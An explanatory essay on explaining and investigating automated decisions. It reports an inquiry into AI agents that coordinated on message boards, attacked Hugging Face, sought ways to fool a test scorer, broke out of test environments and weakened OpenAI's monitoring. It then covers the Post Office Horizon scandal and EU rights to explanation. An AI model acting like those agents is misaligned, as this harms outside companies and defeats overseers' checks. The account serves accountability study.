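Despite these doubts, the investigators established the sequence of events in detail. Late on 8 July, the agent with the impossible task started what became the main message board. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than 1,100 messages there. The next morning, a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget took over the first agent's notes and began assigning work to others.

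The attack on Hugging Face started as a minor project. On 11 July an agent gained access to some of the company's data, and hundreds of others stopped their other work to join. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90 per cent took part. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

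They also reconstructed how the agents had divided the work. The agent with the large budget sent roughly 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active, and the agents it assigned work to often passed parts of it on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from it, directly or through others. Agents declared themselves owners of shared resources, asked others to hold off using them, and vetoed each other's plans.

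Before the third visit, the investigators couldn't tell whether this organisation had any effect or whether the agents were only imitating one. Once they could match messages with transcripts, they found cases where it clearly worked. One agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another objected that this would be manipulating a person, and the first agent dropped the idea. In a less impressive case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and then went ahead.

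The investigators could read the proposal about the email, the objection and the response as the agents had written them, whereas the Rogers Commission had only people's recollections of the half-hour in which Thiokol's managers reversed their advice. Some agents also wrote down risk estimates. One agent proposed an experiment that could make an agent fail its task but would give the others useful information, and several agents tried it. When the agent that proposed it had its turn, it estimated that a more ambitious version would help in fewer than 5 per cent of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20 per cent, so it withdrew.

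### A different motive

In July, the accepted explanation was that the agents had been trying to steal the answers to their test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives this explanation, and Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had little need to steal answers, because within hours of the board's creation they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task in the test. But the agents had also read the paper that introduced the test, and they took it to mean that an automated scorer would check whether they had used the permitted method. They spent the following days looking for ways to fool this scorer. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the scorer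 worked. Cotra compared the agents to students who steal an answer key and then search for the surveillance footage that could expose them.

As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had obtained its answer, so the agents were trying to fool a check that didn't exist, and their answers from the first night would have passed.

Part of the evidence for the new explanation comes from Sol, which classified the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

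| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or login credentials | 66 |
| Seeing what they might find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Sol judged that the scorer was the main reason for about 60 of them, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully. Even if the figures are right, they show that the July explanation was more incomplete than false, because most of the agents were also interested in solutions.

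The order of events is stronger evidence. If the agents could already produce the answers, a wish to steal them can't explain why hundreds attacked another company two days later. This argument doesn't depend on whether a chain of thought gives an agent's real reasons, or on how Sol read it.

Cotra defended describing the agents in terms of motives, which some people object to doing for software. She argued that the models had learned from human writing and that further training had made them good at pursuing goals, so it would be silly not to speak of their motives, though she stressed that these differ from human ones. Zerilli and colleagues recommended this kind of explanation, and here it was informative enough to correct a mistaken account, but it doesn't show how the agents came to have such aims.

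Many agents also recognised they were doing something they shouldn't. One noted that attacking an outside company went beyond its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." People in human organisations might well reason this way too, but few would write it down.

### What nobody could explain

The seven questions did not cover how training had produced this behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. OpenAI has published its own account of the training, but the investigators did not see it before publication and had no mandate to check it. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI says it trained the research model to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. In a heading in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI describes persistence as valuable but able to "amplify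 misalignment".

After reading that report, Cotra said it indicated that earlier training had rewarded agents for some of the behaviours involved, such as trying to break out of their test environments, and might also have rewarded them for setting up message boards. Training couldn't have rewarded the whole plan, because it had included nothing like the attack on Hugging Face. This explanation is plausible and resembles OpenAI's explanation of the goblins, but outsiders can't test either one.

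The test itself probably contributed. Its designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible, and agents with impossible tasks were the most likely to look for ways to cheat. Cotra thinks the impossible tasks mattered more than the test's focus on hacking, partly because OpenAI described an agent that also broke out and cheated on an impossible biology task. To check this, researchers would have to rerun the test with different kinds of impossible task.

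Investigators can't rerun the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and barred even its own researchers from using it. The decision is understandable, but it deprived the inquiry of the main advantage that investigators of AI have over investigators of people. Researchers could have repeated the test many times and counted how often agents set up a message board or attacked an outside company. The repeated tests wouldn't have reproduced the same events, because small differences in what 1,200 agents wrote to each other could have changed what they did next. If OpenAI has kept the encrypted copy intact, those experiments are still possible in principle.

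Some evidence suggests a wider pattern. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from several companies acted against their users' intentions, and Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also broke into real systems during tests. These incidents may or may not share a cause. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened parts of its internal monitoring system and said it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

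### Who set the limits

OpenAI chose the dates the inquiry would cover, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence came from the last week. Those dates left out the earlier message boards in training and the six days after 13 July, when agents broke into part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The agreed questions also didn't cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The confidential version quoted over a hundred passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed the investigators to quote no more than thirty, so they paraphrased the others. They state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also disclose a conflict of interest. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might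 discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. They say that this affected some decisions about drafting and redactions, but that they stand by their conclusions.

Critics said that the team was too small and the scope too narrow, and that no other industry would call the inquiry independent, because OpenAI could withdraw access at any time. One argued that the agents had already been cooperating before the main period began, and that the investigators should have either insisted on seeing how this cooperation started or refused to take part.

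That last objection is partly right. The investigators had the transcript of the agent that started the July message board, so they could explain how that board began. But a transcript from 26 June shows an agent discovering a board that others were already using. The investigators can't say when agents first learned to do this, which is what someone trying to prevent it would most want to know.

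The charge that OpenAI controlled the findings seems weaker. The company invited the investigators back twice, gave them the data that exposed the gaps in its first selection, and let them publish conclusions that embarrassed it. If they had refused to take part, the public would have had only OpenAI's account. The critics have a stronger objection about the questions that nobody was allowed to ask, because a company that sets the scope can cooperate fully within it and still keep its own conduct out of the report.

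### Compared with a public commission

Government agencies were under orders to give the Rogers Commission information, but Wijk and colleagues could only request data from OpenAI. After their first visit they asked for broader data, but OpenAI initially preferred to go ahead without it because collecting it would take too long. OpenAI changed its mind after the second visit, when the random messages had shown how much was missing.

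The investigators also could not rely on testimony from the agents. A commission can recall a manager and show him a document, but a new copy of Sol would remember nothing of the attack. If somebody gave it a transcript, its explanation would be an interpretation of the same evidence that the investigators had. The research model was not available at all. OpenAI's staff could answer questions, but they were still working out what had happened.

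In July, just before this investigation started, METR set out what a proper one would need. It wanted companies to keep systematic records of such incidents, and independent researchers to lead or at least review investigations of the worst ones. The table compares METR's proposals, as The Decoder summarises them, with what the investigators got.

| METR's proposal | The Hugging Face inquiry |
|---|---|
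| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the main model |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | Transcripts covering a little over 90 per cent of activity on the main board from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed questions |
| If possible, retraining without parts of the data to see what changes | None |
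| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

Most of the missing items would explain where the behaviour came from. They are also the most expensive for a company to provide and the most likely to reveal its commercial secrets, so companies will probably be slow to volunteer them. Some critics want a law requiring every sufficiently serious incident to be investigated by a body with powers like those of the agency that investigates American air crashes. Cotra told Axios that the industry needs rules enforced "uniformly and fairly".

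The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed out that the public knows about this incident largely because the agents attacked another company, which noticed. He asked whether anyone outside OpenAI would have heard about it if the agents had only broken into OpenAI's own systems. Cotra answered that no industry standard or authority requires companies to track such incidents systematically and report them. Some reporting rules do exist, but GovAI found that they don't reliably lead to an independent investigation.

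## The Post Office Horizon scandal: an institution that withheld the explanation

OpenAI gave outside investigators access less than three weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, though it set the terms. The people who ran Britain's post offices waited almost twenty years for a court to establish why their accounts might have shown money missing when none was. The cause was Horizon, an ordinary accounting system. Engineers had written its code, could read it and kept a log of its errors.

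### Money that was never missing

Most British post offices are small businesses run by postmasters under contract to the state-owned Post Office. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, reports that the Post Office began installing Fujitsu's Horizon software in about September 1999 and had it in every branch by early 2002. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have. If the postmaster counted less than that, Horizon showed a shortfall, and the Post Office usually told her to pay it.

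Between 2000 and 2013 the Post Office also prosecuted postmasters and their staff in England and Wales for theft, fraud and false accounting. It told the courts, expressly or by implication, that Horizon's data were wholly reliable. Other authorities brought similar cases in Scotland and Northern Ireland. Nobody has an exact total. Guildhall Chambers' *The Post Office* (2024) estimates that the Post Office alone prosecuted 736 people. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system* reports about 1,000 prosecutions, of which only 50 or 60 failed, and says that 236 people went to prison. Thousands more were held responsible for losses that had never happened.

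Some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the installation began that Horizon could show losses or gains that weren't real. The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists the faults and the years in which each occurred. One takes its name from Dalmellington, a village in Scotland. In 2015 somebody at the branch there was recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen didn't close when she pressed Enter, so she pressed it again, and Horizon recorded the same delivery four times:

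(4 × £8,000) − £8,000 = £24,000

Horizon's records now showed the branch holding £24,000 that had never existed. Fujitsu later found more than a hundred similar duplicates going back to 2010. Staff corrected most of them, but a postmaster who hadn't noticed the extra entries would have seen only a large shortfall.

This bug is easy to understand. It was fairly transparent to an engineer with the right records, but opaque, in Humphreys's sense, to the postmaster. Many postmasters have testified that helpline staff told them nobody else was having such problems.

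### The presumption that computers work

Until 2000, English criminal courts accepted a computer record as evidence only if the side relying on it showed that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, thought this had become impractical for large systems and that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by somebody entering the wrong data. Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999, and the repeal took effect while the Post Office was still installing Horizon. From then on, courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

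There is a good case for a presumption like this, because without it a prosecutor who wanted to use a bank statement might have to call one of the bank's engineers. But in the Horizon cases, Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence to the contrary in their files. A postmaster needed those files to show that Horizon was faulty, but she first needed some sign of a fault to persuade a court that anyone should search them.

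Postmasters found the civil courts no easier. Lee Castleton, a postmaster in Yorkshire, had suspected the software all along and had rung the helpline 91 times about shortfalls of about £25,000. When the Post Office sued him, he couldn't afford a lawyer. The judge held that Castleton had to prove that the accounts he had signed were wrong. He couldn't, and in 2007 he was left with a £321,000 bill for the Post Office's costs.

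Middle Temple's *Abuse at the Post Office* concludes from the later appeals that nobody should assume computerised records are always accurate. In January 2025 the government began consulting on the legal presumption that computers work correctly. Changing it might help, but that alone probably wouldn't have saved many postmasters. If a court had demanded proof in 2005, Fujitsu would most likely have stated that Horizon was sound. Prosecutors already had a duty to disclose material that might help the defence, and the Post Office failed to do so.

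### From complaints to a judgment

Postmasters began complaining about false data almost as soon as Horizon arrived. One of them, Alan Bates, has campaigned since about 2003, and in 2009 he and others formed the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance. By then they had plenty of testimony but almost none of the technical records.

In 2012, after pressure from Members of Parliament, the Post Office hired Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants. In an interim report in July 2013, Second Sight said it had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems with the software. It also revealed, 13 years after the first prosecutions, that the Post Office had told it about two defects, which had affected 76 branches. The Post Office then set up a mediation scheme for postmasters, with Second Sight investigating their cases. But it refused to give the accountants its full prosecution files. In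 2015 it ended their contract, and the scheme collapsed.

Postmasters had to sue to find out more. In March 2017, the High Court allowed them to sue as a group, and about 555 did. The Post Office at first resisted handing over Fujitsu's log of known errors. Partway through the trial about Horizon, it asked the judge, Mr Justice Fraser, to step down. He stayed, and in December 2019 he found that bugs could have caused shortfalls in branch accounts. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts without the postmaster knowing, which the Post Office had denied for years.

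Experts for both sides had by then agreed that numerous bugs existed. Fraser said the Post Office's denials amounted to "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat", the Law Gazette reported. His judgment runs to almost 200,000 words, but he put the technical material in an appendix. The High Court's *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) explains that most readers would not need to understand that material. So once the records were available, understanding Horizon was not the main difficulty in practice.

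Legal costs nearly ended the case before it got that far. The Post Office settled for £58 million, but most of this went on legal fees, leaving the claimants with roughly £20,000 each. Bates has since accused the Post Office of "trying to run the victims out of money in the courts", according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*.

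### Quashed convictions and a public inquiry

Fraser's judgment was about the software and did not overturn any convictions. In *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), the Court of Appeal heard the appeals of 42 people whom the Post Office had prosecuted between 2003 and 2013. A public body that reviews possible miscarriages of justice had referred their cases. The judges quashed 39 of the convictions, between 8 and 18 years after the prosecutions. They held that these 39 people could not have had a fair trial and that prosecuting them at all had been an affront to the public conscience. Patel and Smith (2021) describe the judgment as a rare case in which a court found that a private prosecutor had put its own interests above its duties to the court and the defence.

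The appeals also brought out an important document. In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister at a law firm that worked for the Post Office, had written an advice about Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence in its prosecutions. Clarke concluded that Jenkins had known about bugs and failed to mention them, and that the Post Office shouldn't use him as a witness again. According to the *Disclosure note in relation to the context for 'The Clarke Advice'*, the Post Office's lawyers had scheduled the document for disclosure in December 2020. People convicted on the strength of Horizon's data had therefore gone without it for seven years. (Jenkins has said that nobody explained an expert witness's duties to him.)

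In 2020 the government announced a review that could not compel witnesses. Bates refused to take part, which helped turn it into a full statutory inquiry, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal*. Even with legal powers, the inquiry had to postpone hearings in 2023 because the Post Office produced documents late. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry reports that it held 226 days of hearings, heard 298 witnesses and disclosed 2,283,717 pages to the participants. At the reading speed assumed for the Challenger documents, one person would need about 38 working years to read those pages.

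Twenty-five years after the first prosecutions, in July 2025, Williams published the first volume of his report, which covers the harm to postmasters and their compensation. In the introduction he says he is satisfied that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could produce false data, and that the Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". He promises to set out the evidence in a later volume.

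Five more volumes are still to come. Williams wrote in July 2026, in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, that they were some months away and that he would publish them together. He must first warn everyone he intends to criticise and consider their replies. Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*, published at the end of November 2026, reports that the police were waiting for the final report before setting out their timetable. They had interviewed 12 of their 15 suspects and collected more than eight million documents. They hoped to give prosecutors their files by early 2028 if they got enough staff.

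### What the Post Office hid and what it didn't know

The evidence is mixed on whether the Post Office knew the whole truth and concealed it, and Williams has not yet published his findings about individuals.

Some of the concealment was deliberate. In 2010 staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office met to discuss a bug that made discrepancies disappear from a branch's accounts but not from the central records. According to a note of the meeting, branches might lose confidence in Horizon if the bug became widely known, and it might affect court cases. In a second advice, written in August 2013, Clarke recorded hearing of an instruction to shred the minutes of a conference call about Horizon's problems. According to NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide*, the inquiry also heard that the Post Office had paid a widow compensation in instalments and had her sign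 a non-disclosure agreement. Her husband had taken his own life after the Post Office falsely accused him of theft.

In other cases, people at the Post Office avoided finding out. In August 2010 Rod Ismay, a senior manager, wrote an internal report defending Horizon. He advised against an independent review, partly because the Post Office would have to disclose it in court and would have to stop prosecutions if it seemed to doubt Horizon. Nobody carried out the review, so an auditor who later searched the files would find no record of one.

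The Post Office was probably also unaware of some things. Fujitsu's support staff dealt with bugs one at a time, and it isn't clear how much of what they learned reached the Post Office's directors. Paula Vennells, the Post Office's former chief executive, told the inquiry that she had been "too trusting" and had no sense of a conspiracy, according to The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame*. She has an obvious interest in saying so, but Vaughan found that warnings about O-rings at NASA became weaker as they were passed up the hierarchy, without anyone hiding them, and something similar could have happened here. Williams's phrase "knew or should have known" includes both a director who lied and one who never asked.

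Nobody may ever be able to explain many of the individual shortfalls. Investigators needed a branch's detailed transaction records to find the cause, and the Post Office often didn't request them from Fujitsu, which charged for requests beyond an annual allowance. The appeal judges could quash a conviction without identifying the bug behind each shortfall. In 2024, after a television drama had caused public outrage, Parliament passed legislation that exonerated most of the other convicted postmasters without examining each case. This was right for people who had waited so long, but a postmaster may have been cleared and compensated without learning what went wrong in her branch. OpenAI's account of the goblins left a similar gap, since it explained a general habit but didn't explain any particular reply.

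The uncertainty extends to other software. Williams had assumed that the current version of Horizon was much more reliable, but says this assumption may no longer be wholly justified. In October 2026 the government announced an independent investigation of the programs that branches used before Horizon.

### An owner who could have sent an auditor

The British government owned the Post Office, so it was in much the same position as the sovereign in Battistoli's auditor argument. For most of two decades, ministers who asked about Horizon relied largely on what the Post Office and their own civil servants told them. Bates told the inquiry that both were "briefing ministers in the direction they wanted".

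Battistoli is right that much of the explanation could be found in error logs, emails and the memories of Fujitsu's engineers. But getting it out took a lawsuit by 555 people, then appeals, then an inquiry with legal powers. A single postmaster with a £25,000 shortfall had no auditor of their own, while the Post Office paid one law firm £86 million of public money to represent it at the inquiry.

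In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg (2026) argue that the debate about algorithms has concentrated too much on technical opacity and too little on opacity that organisations choose. In economics, a principal relies on an agent to act for her, but the agent may use what only he knows to serve himself instead. Cofone and Strandburg treat organisations that use algorithms to make decisions, including many private companies, as agents of the public. Such organisations often defend secrecy as a way to protect trade secrets or stop people from gaming the system. Those reasons can be genuine, but organisations can also use them to hide bias or poor work.

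The Post Office fits this description well. It was the supposed victim of the thefts and also investigated and prosecuted them. If Horizon was wrong, the Post Office stood to lose its convictions and the money it had collected. It also had a version of the worry about gaming. After winning a trial in 2010, one of its lawyers hoped in an email that the verdict would discourage other defendants from blaming Horizon.

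Cofone and Strandburg propose that organisations should disclose how often their systems are wrong, in which direction, and how errors and decisions are distributed across groups. They think this would reveal no trade secrets and give people little help in gaming the system. If the disclosures showed a suspicious pattern, the organisation would have to disclose more unless it could show why it shouldn't. In the Horizon cases, English courts instead put the burden on the people challenging the system.

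The proposal would be hard to apply to an institution like the Post Office, because calculating an error rate requires knowing which results are wrong. The Post Office treated shortfalls as theft or carelessness, so any error rate it published for Horizon might well have been close to zero. Figures that didn't depend on its judgement, such as the number of shortfalls that postmasters disputed, would have been more informative. A published count of hundreds of similar disputes would have made it much harder to tell each postmaster that she was the only one with a problem, though it would not have proved that Horizon was faulty.

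### If everyone had understood the software

If every postmaster had understood Horizon as well as Fujitsu's best engineers did, some would have caught errors like the one in Dalmellington before the Post Office noticed a shortfall. The helpline would have been less of an obstacle, and defence lawyers would have known which records to ask for.

Most of the other obstacles would have remained. A postmaster would still have needed her branch's data, Fujitsu's log and the money to fight a case. The Post Office would have had the same reasons to resist. Castleton's suspicion was correct, and he still lost his case. People challenging an AI system's decisions would face the same kind of obstacles if its owner withheld the logs and refused access to the model, even if researchers were able to interpret such a system perfectly.

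People who think AI is especially opaque can reply, drawing on Burrell's distinction between secrecy and complexity, that a court can order somebody to disclose a document but can't order a complicated system to become simple. The group litigation supports them. The Post Office had kept its secret for most of two decades, but less than three years after the court allowed the group to sue, the judge had a detailed account of what was wrong with Horizon. Fujitsu had logged faults in language that other engineers could understand. A language model's parameters contain no such descriptions, so investigators who obtained them through a court order would still have to do research to work out why the model behaved as it did.

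But an order to disclose is less powerful in practice than this suggests. Somebody has to know enough to ask for it and be able to pay for the case. It comes after people have gone to prison, and it can't recover shredded minutes or a review that nobody carried out. It may also produce so many documents that the explanation remains hard to find, as happened with Williams's 2.3 million pages. And complexity can become easier to deal with over time. Researchers who couldn't trace a model's answer in 2020 can sometimes do so now, if the owner has kept the model, whereas witnesses to a decision made in 2000 may have forgotten it after more than 25 years.

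The reply is still right about one kind of explanation. Cofone and Strandburg think that people often overstate technical opacity, because a company can disclose much about even an inscrutable algorithm, including what data it was trained on and how its designers set it up. With this information and access to the model, an investigator could rerun a decision and test what had influenced it. But neither would give her an engineer's written explanation of what had gone wrong, which is what the postmasters' lawyers eventually found in Fujitsu's files.

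## A refused contract: what the law says a person must be told

Postmasters who asked how Horizon had calculated a shortfall depended on what the Post Office chose to tell them. People in the European Union have a legal right to ask about some automated decisions. A woman in Austria used that right after a mobile phone operator refused her a €10-a-month contract, and she spent years in court over what the answer had to contain.

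### Ten euros a month

The operator had relied on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company whose automated check found her not creditworthy. The woman, whom the courts call CK, complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her anything more.

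In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found in CK's favour. Dun & Bradstreet had told her that it gave "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her, and the court held that this didn't let her understand how the company had reached her score. Dun & Bradstreet still told her nothing more. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough, so CK went to court again.

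This time the court appointed an expert, who listed what CK needed: the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check all this, the expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The court had good reason to want a check. The operator had refused CK a contract costing €10 a month because it judged her too great a risk, yet the information she later received showed that her credit standing was very good.

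### What the judges required

The Vienna court put its questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which tells national courts how to interpret EU law. Legal scholars had long disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that it did. A company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It must do so briefly and in plain language, however complicated the calculation is.

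The CJEU reasoned that people need an explanation mainly so that they can put their side of the case and contest the decision. Sending CK a complex formula, or a description of every step, is not enough, because it could be accurate without helping her do either. The judges suggested instead telling her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

But with her data and the formula, CK or her expert could recalculate the score and check whether the company was telling the truth. A short explanation is easier to understand, but it doesn't allow that check and is easier to make up. The CJEU did not clearly say whether CK was entitled to enough information to check the explanation herself. It did hold that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any real difference between the two results. One possibility it considered was that the company had never shown her the profile it prepared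 for the operator.

The CJEU was clearer about trade secrets. A company that wants to keep something secret must show it to the court or the data protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much she may see. Such a rule would have helped the postmasters. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the CJEU ruled that no country may decide this in advance. A judge may therefore examine a formula and decide that CK may not see it.

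### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a credit agency's score counts as such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with someone. The CJEU had already ruled on this in 2023, so the agency can't avoid the right just by arguing that the phone operator made the decision. But if an employee weighs the score against other evidence and then refuses, the GDPR right may not apply.

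Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, fills part of this gap. It lets a person ask an organisation what role a high-risk AI system played in its decision and what the main elements of the decision were, even if a human made the final choice. The right applies only if the decision has legal effects or affects her about as seriously, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, notes in *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

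It is hard to say when people can start using this right. The original date was 2 August 2026. Amendments in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed the main duties for systems such as credit scorers to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amendments don't change its date, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026.

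Two other provisions limit how useful that reading is. The amendments postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, and it is unclear how anyone could enforce a right about high-risk systems until those rules apply. The Act also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Until a court settles the matter, someone in CK's position would do better to rely on the GDPR.

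### What human deciders have to explain

If an employee of the phone operator had read CK's application and turned her down on instinct, she would not have had the right she used against Dun & Bradstreet. Job applicants are in a similar position. A German company twice rejected Galina Meister for a software job without an interview, and in 2012 the CJEU ruled that EU law didn't entitle her even to learn whether the company had hired somebody else. A refusal to tell her anything could, however, count as evidence of discrimination. For private companies, European law therefore already applies the double standard that Zerilli and colleagues object to.

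The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses someone credit to give her the main specific reasons, or tell her that she can ask for them, whether a loan officer or a computer made the decision. The lender can't just tell her that her score was too low. According to the official commentary on the rules, the reasons must be the ones the lender actually used, even if she can't see what one of them, such as the age of a car, has to do with repaying a loan. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

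Public authorities usually have to explain more than private companies do. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the EU's own administration to give reasons for its decisions, and many countries have similar laws. English law imposes no general duty, but statutes and judges require reasons in many situations. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court ruled that courts may uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted, so the agency's lawyers can't defend the decision with arguments they think of later.

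Judges seldom ask whether an agency's stated reasons were its officials' real reasons. But in 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census, because the evidence suggested that officials had contrived that explanation.

Juries in England and the United States normally give no reasons, and English law makes it a crime for jurors to reveal most of what they said to each other. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a jury needn't give reasons, provided the defendant can understand the verdict in some other way, such as through the judge's directions or the jury's answers to precise questions about the charges. Belgium lost because the questions in Taxquet's murder trial had been too vague. A jury is about as opaque as a decision-maker can be, and courts tolerate this because so much of the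 rest of the trial is open, including the charge, the evidence and the arguments on both sides.

### How software produces an explanation

A company that can't follow its own model needs another way to explain what the model did. One method is to find a change in the person's data that would have changed the result. Suppose a lender uses this formula and accepts anyone who scores at least 10:

score = 0.5 × income in thousands − 2 × missed payments

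An applicant with an income of 24,000 and two missed payments scores 12 − 4 = 8, so the lender refuses her. The lender can truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with an income of 28,000, which would have raised her score to 14 − 4 = 10, or with only one missed payment, which would have raised it to 12 − 2 = 10.

Researchers call statements like these counterfactual explanations, and the CJEU suggested something similar. For a complicated model, a program can find them by altering the application and rerunning the model until the answer changes.

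Another method, SHAP, divides the result among the factors that produced it. It comes from game theory, and *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) illustrates it with two people sharing a taxi. If Alice calls the taxi, her ride costs $10, and Bob adds $10 by joining her. If Bob calls it, his ride costs $15, and Alice adds $5. Alice's share is the average of what she adds in the two cases, or $7.50, and Bob's is $12.50. In the same way, SHAP estimates how much each factor, such as income or missed payments, adds to the score on average.

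The answer also depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with. Imagine that the average applicant has an income of 30,000 and one missed payment, and therefore scores 13, while those who only just pass have an average income of 25,000 and one missed payment, and score 10.5. For this simple formula, the method divides the gap between their scores and her 8 as follows:

| Comparison group | Effect of her income | Effect of her missed payments | Total gap |
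|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −3 | −2 | −5 |
| Applicants who just passed | −0.5 | −2 | −2.5 |

Her income hurt her most when she was compared with all applicants, but her missed payments hurt her most when she was compared with those who just passed. The commentary on American lending law lets lenders use either comparison to choose their reasons, so two honest lenders with the same formula could send her letters with different reasons.

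LIME explains a complicated model by fitting a much simpler one to its behaviour. Each explanation holds only for cases similar to the one in question, just as a straight line can touch a curve at one point without following the rest of it. Two people refused by the same model may therefore receive explanations that give the same factors different weights.

### The charge of rationalisation

Boris Babic, a philosopher and statistician, and Glenn Cohen, a law professor, argue in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023) that methods such as LIME and SHAP offer people "fool's gold". They object that the explanations are neither unique nor sincere, and that programs produce them after the fact. The explanation of why a model refused someone comes from a second model, which had no part in the refusal.

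Babic has compared this to a case in which a judge denies a prisoner parole and a court clerk, asked why, says the prisoner was wearing an orange shirt. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, he used the example to show how such methods find a rationale that fits the data without explaining much. If prisoners always wear orange, the clerk's theory fits every refusal, but the prisoner can't improve his chances by changing his shirt.

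The complaint that explanations aren't unique seems the weakest. The lender's formula above is fully transparent, yet the applicant still has two true explanations because she could have reached the pass mark in more than one way. Babic and Cohen would prefer companies to use simple models like this where they can, but some applicants would still have more than one explanation.

The charge of insincerity is more serious, and it is largely right about LIME, whose simple model may use a factor that the real one ignored. The CJEU's phrase "actually applied" presumably rules out an explanation that is true only of a substitute model. But if a company reruns the real model with a higher income and the answer changes, it has learned a fact about the real model. That fact isn't a rationalisation, even though the company learned it after the decision. The company can still mislead the applicant by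 choosing which fact to report. If a different address would also have got her the loan, for example, the company might prefer to tell her about her income.

Babic and Cohen also warn that these explanations are a poor guide to what people should do next. The refused applicant might spend two years raising her income to 28,000 and then find that the lender has changed its formula. A lender could promise to honour its explanation for, say, six months, but the CJEU's ruling doesn't require it to.

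They admit that simple models are sometimes less accurate, and they think it better to confront that loss openly. For images or long texts, the loss may be large. A credit score usually depends on a limited number of facts that fit easily in a table, so for someone like CK the loss might be small enough to accept.

### A right to a justification instead

Babic, Cohen and the philosopher Julian Savulescu argue in a 2026 paper that people affected by automated decisions need a justification more than an explanation. In philosophers' terms, an explanation gives the motivating reasons behind a decision, and a justification gives the normative reasons in its favour.

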